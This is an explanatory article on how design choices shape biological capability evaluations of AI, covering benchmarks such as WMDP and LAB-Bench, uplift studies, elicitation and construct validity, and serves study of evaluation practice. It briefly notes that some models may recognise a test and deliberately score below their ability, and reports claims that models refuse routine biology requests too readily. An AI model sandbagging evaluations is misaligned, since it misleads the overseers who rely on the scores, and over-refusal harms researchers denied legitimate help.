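# How design choices shape what biological capability evaluations of AI show

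## What a biological capability evaluation is

A biological capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system performs specified tasks in biology. Some evaluations consist of multiple-choice questions about cells and viruses. In others, the AI works through a research task over many steps, writing code and operating scientific software. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators also test biological AI models, which learn from biological data and produce outputs such as DNA sequences or protein structures. Companies and governments use the results to judge how much an AI system could help someone who wanted to cause harm with biology, and what precautions are needed.

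### Why biology, and who runs the tests

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine. Developers want their models to be good at biology. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the American think tank RAND who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security problems, spoke of faster drug discovery and new cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

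Biological attacks are very rare, and a common explanation is that the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the concern that widely available AI could make up for some of what these people lack, and how limited the evidence is. There has been no AI-enabled biological attack on the scale people fear, so nobody can estimate the danger from past cases. Tests of AI systems provide some of the missing evidence.

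Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their own models and describe the tests in model reports, also called system cards, which accompany a new model. Anthropic notes that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentions biological risk. Government institutes also test these companies' models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that independent evaluations give a fuller picture of a system's capabilities and safeguards than developers may find for themselves. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before deployment. Evaluators outside industry and government include RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The European Union's AI Act now mandates evaluations of general-purpose models that present systemic risk, but *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024)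 found no standards for the quality of such evaluations.

Developers use the results to help decide which safeguards a system needs, who may use it, how closely to monitor use, and whether to release it at all. Many set capability thresholds in advance at which stronger safeguards apply. In 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards after test results improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model could help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. OpenAI and Google took similar precautions that year. A developer may also ask only how risky a new model is relative to one it has already evaluated. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes comparisons in which the developer judges this by checking whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests.

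### The kinds of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published a taxonomy that classifies evaluations by both method and domain. It lists three main methods: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Agentic evaluations and safeguard evaluations overlap with these but raise enough problems of their own to need separate introductions.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators give to every model in the same way, usually with automatic grading, so they can compare scores and repeat the test easily. A harmless question might describe a yeast culture that stopped growing overnight and offer four possible explanations. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions like this, on harder material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May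 2026, leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

An agentic evaluation gives an AI complex tasks that require it to interact with an environment, as opposed to questions that call for knowledge (*Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*). The AI runs inside a scaffold, software that lets it plan, call tools and see the results before its next step. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agentic biology tests, is to write code for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small measured volumes between containers. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested whether seven AI agents could choose suitable biological software and operate it. The agents managed the first interactions, which could lower the expertise a user needs,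 and the team called for targeted tests of what agents can design. Such tests have become more pressing because agents may increasingly run several biological tools across a whole workflow, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats this prospect as both a scientific benefit and a security problem.

In a red-team exercise, testers, usually experts, interact with a model live while posing as someone trying to misuse it, and adapt their approach to its responses. In a harmless version, a microbiologist might spend an afternoon trying to get a complete plan for growing a safe laboratory bacterium from a chatbot, asking for more detail wherever the advice is vague. The method is well suited to finding risks that nobody thought to write a question about. It is harder to repeat than a benchmark because two testers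 will not have the same conversation.

A safeguard evaluation tests the controls around a model, such as refusals and filters. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares how often AI systems refuse routine biology requests with how often they refuse requests constructed to be risky. A system can fail by refusing the routine requests or by answering the risky ones. LatchBio complains that current models refuse too readily and so disrupt legitimate research, but the company also designed the benchmark.

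An uplift study measures how much AI helps people perform a task. Researchers give one group access to AI and another group only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how well they do on the same tasks. Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit, ran the first randomised trial of this kind in a wet lab, where participants handle real biological materials. It recruited 153 people with minimal biology experience and assigned them tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group with internet access alone.

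Models scored far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test but did not significantly help novices in that trial. The results are compatible because the test measured how well models answer written questions, while the trial measured how well novices do lab work with a model's help. A model can identify the cause of a failed experiment from a written description, but a novice using it may be unable to describe the failure properly or to tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, reported that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers.

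The Forum's second dimension is domain, the subject an evaluation covers. The four domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning (such as reviewing literature or interpreting figures), hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes, in which the model carries out steps itself. For hazardous knowledge, the Forum divides making a biological threat into six steps, from first ideas to amplifying an attack's effects, so that evaluators can say which step a test covers. Safeguard evaluations can cover any of these domains. They test a system with its protections in place, whereas most other biology evaluations take place after a developer has finished training the model to be useful but before it adds those protections.

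In practice, these types of evaluation overlap. The Forum lists a 2024 RAND study of AI and large-scale biological attacks as both a red-team exercise and a controlled study. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about his team's work at RAND, Wei gives a RAND red-team report as an example of an uplift study. He arranges evaluations on a ladder, with multiple-choice questions at the bottom, then questions with free-text answers, then long tasks that the AI carries out partly or wholly alone, and uplift studies with human participants at the top. Each step up is closer to what would happen in the real world and requires more money, time and expertise.

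Cost is a major reason benchmarks dominate. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a well-powered uplift study costs millions. Evaluators can run an existing benchmark on each new model for a fraction of what it cost to build. Nobody can afford a large laboratory trial for every release, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the trial finishes. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in this argument, but it also concedes that well-run uplift studies provide more convincing evidence and that the link between benchmark scores and potential for harm is poorly understood.

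### The system and the procedure

Given this variety, two evaluators can publish results about the same model that seem to contradict each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a group set up to deal with this problem. NTI's biosecurity programme convenes the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the participants come from organisations that evaluate AI in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group starts from the premise that a result describes how one particular system performed under one particular test procedure. A statement like "model X scores 60% on biology" leaves out most of the details of the system and the procedure.

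The system, or system configuration, includes the model and its setup during the test: the standing instructions it received, settings such as how long it may reason before answering, the scaffold, the tools, and any active safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluators' access, the resources they could use for elicitation (drawing out good performance), the scoring method, and the baseline against which they compare the result. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, whose top settings on some models are "high" and "max". The choice between those two can affect a score, and reports do not always mention it.

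Suppose two groups put the same 200 questions to the same model. The first group uses the public version, with its refusals active and no internet access, and gets 90 correct answers (45%). The developer gives the second group a version without safeguards, and the group adds web search and gets 140 (70%). Neither group has made a mistake. The first score is a better guide to what an ordinary user of the public version would get, and the second to what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A reader who saw both scores but not the configurations might conclude that the model had improved or that one of the groups was careless.

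Real evaluations have produced results like these invented numbers. *Same Biology, Different Scores* examines how tools affect a model's biology scores. It reports that the mere presence of a tool interface triggered refusals, which disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. Standard multiple-choice tests do not distinguish such a refusal from a lack of ability. Tools for running code also sometimes worsened performance on tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

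NTI distinguishes capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies, which measure different things and support different conclusions. Capability evaluations estimate what a model or configured system can do. A low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators made an adequate effort to elicit it. Safeguard evaluations provide evidence about the controls in the configuration tested, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer. Uplift studies estimate how much AI changes human performance, and their findings depend on the participants, their tasks, the other resources they could use, and whether the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful effect.

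None of these directly measures biological risk. To infer risk from a score, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what now stops them. The evaluator also needs evidence that the AI's ability would weaken one of those obstacles or make the harm worse. If the obstacle is a lack of materials or hands-on skill, a higher score on a knowledge test may mean very little. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by evaluators in China, similarly separates what a model can do, who might misuse it, and under what conditions.

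### Five stages of choice

Somebody has to decide every detail of the system and the procedure. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) group these decisions into five stages: defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting an evaluation. They write about "AI scientists", agentic systems that can carry out multi-step scientific tasks, and draw on their own evaluations. They argue that choices at every stage materially affect what a result implies about risk, and that evaluators often leave those choices implicit or under-documented. The paper is mainly for policymakers, but also for funders and biosecurity practitioners, who have to act on results that other people produced.

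The list refines earlier guidance. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI in all fields, has four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The newer list makes defining and scoring separate stages. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) likewise covers defining objectives before it turns to implementing and running a test.

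The five stages come from work on agents, but they also fit a simple question benchmark. In the yeast culture example, an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot is good at troubleshooting.

1. Defining: the evaluator decides what "troubleshooting" means. Recognising the right explanation among four is one ability, and working out what to ask a confused student is another.
2. Designing: the evaluator chooses the number and type of questions, decides who will write them, and picks a comparison, which could be professional microbiologists, first-year students or last year's model.
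3. Running: the evaluator fixes the version of the chatbot, its settings and tools, and the number of attempts it gets at each question.
4. Scoring: someone has to settle whether a half-right explanation earns credit, whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, and who judges the doubtful cases.
5. Documenting: the evaluator decides how much of all this to publish.

An omission at the last stage can spoil careful work at the other four. If the evaluator doesn't report the reasoning setting, a second group that repeats the test and gets a different score can't tell whether the chatbot changed or only the setting did.

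## The steps from a test score to a claim about risk

Developers that publish a model's score on a biology test often also say whether the model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The score supports that claim only if several assumptions hold, and evaluators have tested some of these assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

### From a high score to higher risk

The argument from a high score runs like this:

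1. The system scored well on a set of tasks.
2. The tasks measure the ability that the evaluators meant to measure.
3. The tested system resembles one that an attacker could actually use.
4. Lack of that ability now stops some people who would otherwise cause harm.
5. Access to the AI would remove this obstacle.
6. Therefore the AI raises the risk of a biological attack.

There is strong evidence that the best current models score highly. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model scored above every human expert on SecureBio's written biology tests. Its results on agentic tests were also strong, but less conclusive. OpenAI had switched off a filter on biological content for these tests, so SecureBio did not test the system an ordinary customer would get. Whether an attacker could get something like the unfiltered version depends on how well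 the filter works and how easily someone could avoid it.

A high score may also reflect something other than the intended ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a model can solve some tests on biological sequences using simple statistics, such as sequence length. In addition, success on a written test may not predict success in a laboratory.

The remaining premises are about people, and a test score contains no information about what stops them. The obstacle probably differs between attackers, since a novice may lack knowledge while a trained virologist has the knowledge but lacks a motive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies rest on different assumptions about the attacker. A benchmark has no user who could ask the model the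 wrong question or misread its answer. A study of novices gives little information about how much a trained biologist would gain.

Someone who is 80% confident in each of premises 2 to 5, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any of them is false, the AI might still raise the risk in some way the argument leaves out, but the score would not be evidence of it.

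### From a low score to safety

A low score can support the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, calls this an inability argument. In its standard form, a red team works out how people could cause unacceptable harm with the AI if it had no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler than the harmful ones, so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the harmful plans. The developer gives the AI extra training on the proxy tasks to bring out whatever ability it has. If the AI still fails, the developer can argue that it is incapable of the harm. The argument also requires that the AI stay incapable when people modify it after release, and that the red team be roughly as good at thinking of harmful strategies as the people who might use them.

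An easy test can be enough to rule out a capability, but passing it doesn't show that the capability is present. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel either. Biology benchmarks have the same limitation. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evaluations published by eight AI developers. They took a poor benchmark result as a good sign that a model adds very little risk, and a good result as highly ambiguous.

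The swimmer also has to be trying. SecureBio treats scores as lower bounds on what a model can do, because a motivated user with plenty of time may get more out of it with better tools, further training or more careful prompts. Some models may also recognise a test and perform below their ability, a problem that evaluators have not solved. (Scores can be too high as well, for example when the answers have leaked into a model's training data.)

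*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first, and that they would have to justify their capability thresholds and the validity of their tests. Inability arguments have since become harder to make. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that rapid progress on benchmarks was making it increasingly difficult to rule out large-scale risks from near-future models. A developer whose model passes every available test can no longer make an inability argument, even if the model is harmless.

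### What a pass or a failure does to the probability

An invented example shows how unequal the two arguments can be. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, meaning they would substantially help some attacker. Dangerous models pass a certain test 95% of the time. Other models pass it 60% of the time, because they can answer the questions but couldn't help anyone complete the practical work.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 190 of those pass. Of the other 800, 480 pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 28% (190 of 670). The remaining 330 models fail, and 10 of them are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability to about 3%.

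Now suppose poor elicitation halves both pass rates, perhaps because the evaluators allowed too little time or left out a useful tool. Dangerous models then pass 47.5% of the time and the others 30%.

| | Full elicitation: pass | Full elicitation: fail | Weak elicitation: pass | Weak elicitation: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (200) | 190 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Other models (800) | 480 | 320 | 240 | 560 |
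| Probability that such a model is dangerous | 28% | 3% | 28% | 16% |

A pass is as informative as before, because dangerous models are still about 1.6 times as likely to pass as the others, but a failure is much less informative because more than half of the dangerous models now fail. A failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%. Without a description of the elicitation, a reader who sees "the model failed" can't tell whether that probability is about 3% or 16%.

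A harder test would make a pass more informative. If only 10% of the harmless models passed, while 95% of the dangerous ones still did, a pass would raise the probability to about 70%. Running more tests of the original kind would help less. Two passes would bring the probability to about 39% if the tests were independent, but two written tests probably share weaknesses, so a model that passes one for the wrong reasons may also pass the other. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and how much more they show than a single evaluation would depends on how different they are from each other.

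The starting estimate also matters. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, and a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance. After the model passes the original test, the sceptic should raise their estimate to about 3% and the pessimist to about 61%. The gap between them grows from 48 to 58 percentage points, even if they agree completely about the result.

SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. If it were 50 times worse, precautions would be worth taking whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeded about 2%. Even if the model failed the test under full elicitation, that would not justify dropping them.

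### What stops attackers now

In practice, people disagree about that starting figure, largely because they disagree about what prevents attacks today. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is the real barrier. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain very rare, which may be due more to a lack of motive than a lack of skill. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that much of the other evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties is confidential, to prevent misuse.

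Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the evidence for concern was weak. They asked whether there was a sound threat model for how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. For chatbots, they found four studies of whether AI helps people gather information and plan. In the earliest, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The study concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not specify how many people took part. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four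 studies.

Even if these studies had found a clear benefit, most of the argument for risk would still have been unproven. An attacker with a good plan still has to obtain materials, produce a pathogen and release it, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that linked better information to success at those later steps. They recommended analysing the whole chain of steps. They reached a similar conclusion about specialised biological AI models, which still need skilled users and whose designs cause no harm until someone makes them in a laboratory.

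The review is better evidence of how little researchers knew in 2024 than of how safe AI is today. Its studies were small enough to miss real effects, and they tested models that are now several generations old. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers that would bear some of the cost of stricter testing. The review calls the risk a future one and says that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

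#### The objection from tacit knowledge

Sceptics often explain the gap between information and success by pointing to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. OpenAI used the same reasoning in its 2024 model report for o1. It argued that early versions of the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace.

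In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a requirement, and that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI could help both novices and people who already have skills. Their main historical case is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 without formal scientific training, using online material and solving problems as they came up. From this case and others, they drew up a list of "elements of success" in technical projects, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, that a language model can describe. They then held dialogues with three models from 2024 about producing a virus in the laboratory. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

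How far this answers the sceptics depends partly on what tacit knowledge is. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities that someone could make explicit, and know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. After models beat virologists at troubleshooting questions, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to *Transformer* that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can. Harvard's Belfer Center also expects language models to substitute for knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

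Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks this definition is too narrow. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work together. Other skills are unconscious, and people pass them on only by working side by side for a long time. Some knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Her main example is a Soviet weapon designed in Russia and produced at a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory had detailed instructions and samples but took five years to succeed, and its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the Russian designers came to work beside them. She adds that a novice can't tell when an AI's instructions are wrong, and that even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and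 conditions.

Neither historical case is conclusive. The Norwegian's success shows that one determined amateur could do difficult chemistry, but he was not working with living organisms, and nobody knows how many others tried and failed. The Soviet factory was trying to reproduce a military weapon, a more demanding goal than some attackers would set themselves, though it also had trained staff and state funding that a lone attacker would lack. The dialogues with AI models are evidence that the instructions were accurate, but they don't show whether a novice could have followed them, which is the point in dispute. The first large wet-lab trial provides more direct evidence on that point, and it found no significant benefit for novices from models available in mid-2025.

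#### The objection from infrastructure

A person with perfect instructions still needs a suitable laboratory. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say such laboratories are expensive to build and run, and hard to acquire without anyone noticing.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of questions on hazardous knowledge, gives three replies to this objection. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology may make equipment easier to obtain in future. Some kinds of knowledge help a person work around a shortage of equipment or materials. And knowledge of more dangerous threats can increase the expected damage even if the other barriers remain. These are reasons to keep testing knowledge, but they don't establish how much a high score raises the risk today. Ho and Berg add that infrastructure is no obstacle for the many people who already have access to laboratories.

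Ho and Berg found that developers' evaluations covered physical skill and infrastructure marginally at best. Most were question benchmarks or text-based exercises, and developers described many of the rest in too little detail for outsiders to tell what they measured. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, four of the eight developers they reviewed. But they only partly agreed with the sceptics, and argued that high scores on tests of practical troubleshooting should still raise concern. They noted that virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge is not physical.

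They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also judged that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards in 2025. The two judgements are consistent because Anthropic had said that it could no longer rule the danger out, and that claim needs much less evidence than a claim that the danger exists.

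### Ranking the evidence and estimating the risk

Much of this dispute is about what sort of evidence ought to persuade anyone. SecureBio ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers:

1. Theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and lessons from past weapons programmes
2. Evaluations, from multiple-choice tests to agentic tasks
3. Real-world uplift studies in laboratories
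4. Actual attacks or near-misses involving AI

SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are more informative than theory and much cheaper than clinical trials. It does not give a separate tier of evidence to transcripts of conversations with a model, like those Brent and McKelvey collected. Such transcripts can prove that a capability exists, but SecureBio wants better evidence to support them.

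The higher tiers have weaknesses too. An uplift study with the wrong participants, or tasks of the wrong difficulty, can miss a real danger, and readers may conclude that there is none. Ho and Berg point out that such a study can also exaggerate the danger if it gives participants a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. Even an actual attack might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI.

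SecureBio proposes linking evaluations to uplift studies through "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record where participants in a laboratory study went wrong and what the AI had told them, then write test questions about the same difficulties. If a model failed to warn novices about a common mistake, and its successor gives the warning in a written test, that is some evidence that the successor would have helped them more. Evaluators could repeat the written test for every new model at little cost. Nobody has yet shown that such questions predict performance in the laboratory.

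Other researchers have tried to estimate the risk itself. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model combines six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share who would be caught or stopped
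- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helped attackers plan. Without new safeguards, his estimate of the annual probability of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. The ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. He also doubled the share of graduates who would try, so part of the rise comes from an assumption about motive. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

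A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These figures make the experts' assumptions explicit, but they still rest on judgement about how test results relate to real-world risk.

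Parry, Williams and colleagues had a rare chance to check such judgements. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the wet-lab trial before they were known. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold difference raised their median estimate of the risk only about twofold, to 0.7%.

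## Defining the task and the ability it stands for

In testing, a construct is the ability that evaluators want to measure. They cannot directly observe a construct such as "skill at laboratory troubleshooting", so they set tasks that should require the skill and infer it from the results. A test has construct validity to the extent that this inference is sound.

A test can lack validity because it is too narrow, like a driving test that never leaves the car park. Its scores can also depend on something other than the ability it is meant to measure, like a driving test with instructions in a language the driver can't read. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a large set of biology research tasks, reports a case of the second problem. GPT-5.2 Pro scored poorly when the evaluators supplied DNA sequences as files, but the interface they used did not accept those file types, so the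 low score was not evidence about the model's skill with sequences.

Reliability, a different property, means that a test gives much the same result each time someone repeats it. A model might score 95% on every run of a quiz in which the longest option is always correct, but the quiz would be measuring the model's ability to spot the longest option. Reliability still matters, because a score that swings by 30 points between runs can't be a good measure of anything stable.

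A task's difficulty is separate from how well it measures the intended ability. An evaluator could make a troubleshooting question much harder by also asking for the catalogue number of the growth medium, but this would make the question a worse test of troubleshooting.

Narrowly defined abilities are easier to test well. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that each SecureBio evaluation aims to measure one specific capability. The team can then combine several evaluations to cover a particular route to harm, and combine them differently if the threat changes.

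### One laboratory skill, four tests

Suppose an evaluation is meant to measure skill at serial dilution, which means weakening a liquid repeatedly by the same factor. A student mixes one millilitre of food dye into a tube holding nine millilitres of water. She mixes one millilitre from that tube into a second tube of nine millilitres of water, then one millilitre from the second tube into a third. The liquid in the third tube should be a thousandth as strong as the original dye. An evaluator could test this skill in at least four ways.

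| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: "How strong is the dye in the third tube?", with four options | The test-taker recognised the right fraction, ruled out the others, or guessed | That they could work out the procedure without being given options |
| Open answer: "Explain how to make this dye 1,000 times weaker" | They can produce a correct plan | That they would notice a mistake or measure accurately |
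| Troubleshooting: "The volumes were right, but the third tube is far too dark. What probably went wrong?" | They can connect a described symptom with a likely cause, such as dye clinging to an unrinsed pipette | That they would have noticed the symptom or known which details to report |
| Doing it, with an instrument to check the final colour | They can make an accurate dilution with this equipment | That they understand the method or could adapt it to other equipment |

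Passing the practical test doesn't guarantee passing the others. A careful child with a recipe might make a perfect dilution without knowing what fraction of the dye is left. A language model can't take the practical test alone because it needs a robot or a person to handle the tubes, so the result depends on that helper as well as the model.

A written test could still be a good substitute for the practical one if the same people tended to pass both. Suppose 100 students take the troubleshooting question and the practical test, and accurate dilutions are made by 45 of the 60 who pass the question and 10 of the 40 who fail it. A student from this group has a 55% chance of practical success overall, but a 75% chance if we know they passed the question.

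The same figures would not apply to a language model. Students usually learn to troubleshoot by doing the work, so their written and practical skills tend to develop together. A model learns mostly from text, so it could answer the question very well and still be unable to guide a beginner through the dilution.

### Why evaluators use proxy tasks

Directly testing whether an AI could help someone make a biological weapon would involve making one, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Each proxy leaves out part of what a direct test would measure.

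Some proxies replace dangerous knowledge with related knowledge. Publishing questions about the most dangerous details would create an information hazard, meaning that true information could help someone cause harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore tests knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is close to it, or is a component of it. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and lawyers helped check the remaining ones against American export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information. The evaluator has to assume that a model's knowledge of the safer material indicates its knowledge of the hazardous material.

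Evaluators can also substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one. For one of the tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of high-risk ones. They wrote 60 full laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for these organisms and drew 400 multiple-choice questions from them. A substitute may resemble the dangerous organism in most respects but differ in whatever makes the dangerous one hard to work with. Models should refuse fewer questions about harmless organisms, although one model still refused 3–4% of the questions in Meta's proxy tests.

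Evaluators also save money by replacing laboratory work with written answers, and long projects with short questions. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg estimated that question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Even LABBench2, whose designers wanted realistic tasks, leaves out physical laboratory work, ambiguous goals and projects that last days or weeks.

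A multiple-choice question about a low-risk organism differs in several ways from the real-world task it stands for, and each substitution needs its own justification. Meta lists construct validity as a limitation of its biological tests because they do not cover every capability that could help someone in the real world.

### Hazardous knowledge in quiz form

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version published at a 2024 machine-learning conference has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology. Another version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, so two WMDP scores may not be based on the same questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Development cost more than $200,000.

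The benchmark is meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to help researchers develop unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The second purpose is why the questions are mostly about offensive knowledge. Removing a model's knowledge of laboratory safety, for example, would hurt legitimate users.

A quiz suits research on unlearning because researchers can run it automatically before and after each change to a model. In one experiment, unlearning lowered a small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would produce. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

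The WMDP paper also tested whether its public questions were a good proxy. It gave two models, before and after unlearning, 122 biology questions that had been withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. The paper took this as evidence that models with lower scores are less capable of helping with malicious use. However, the test used only two models, and the withheld questions came from the same project in the same format. It shows that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, but not that either set can stand in for the ability to help an attacker.

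The WMDP team accepts that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also say that some questions test tacit knowledge, including troubleshooting. Ho and Berg, however, thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. A high score on WMDP is good evidence that a model recognises correct statements about hazardous subjects, but much weaker evidence that it could give useful advice to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

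WMDP scores are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2025, Ho and Berg already considered the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that strong models' scores were too high to distinguish between them.

### Planted errors in laboratory protocols

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, tests skills closer to a scientist's daily work, such as searching the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. For its ProtocolQA section, question writers changed or removed a step in published laboratory protocols, described a bad result, and asked which correction would fix it. In a harmless example, the writer might set the temperature in a yeast protocol high enough to kill the yeast, report that nothing grew, and offer four possible changes. Meta ran ProtocolQA as a set of 82 multiple-choice questions.

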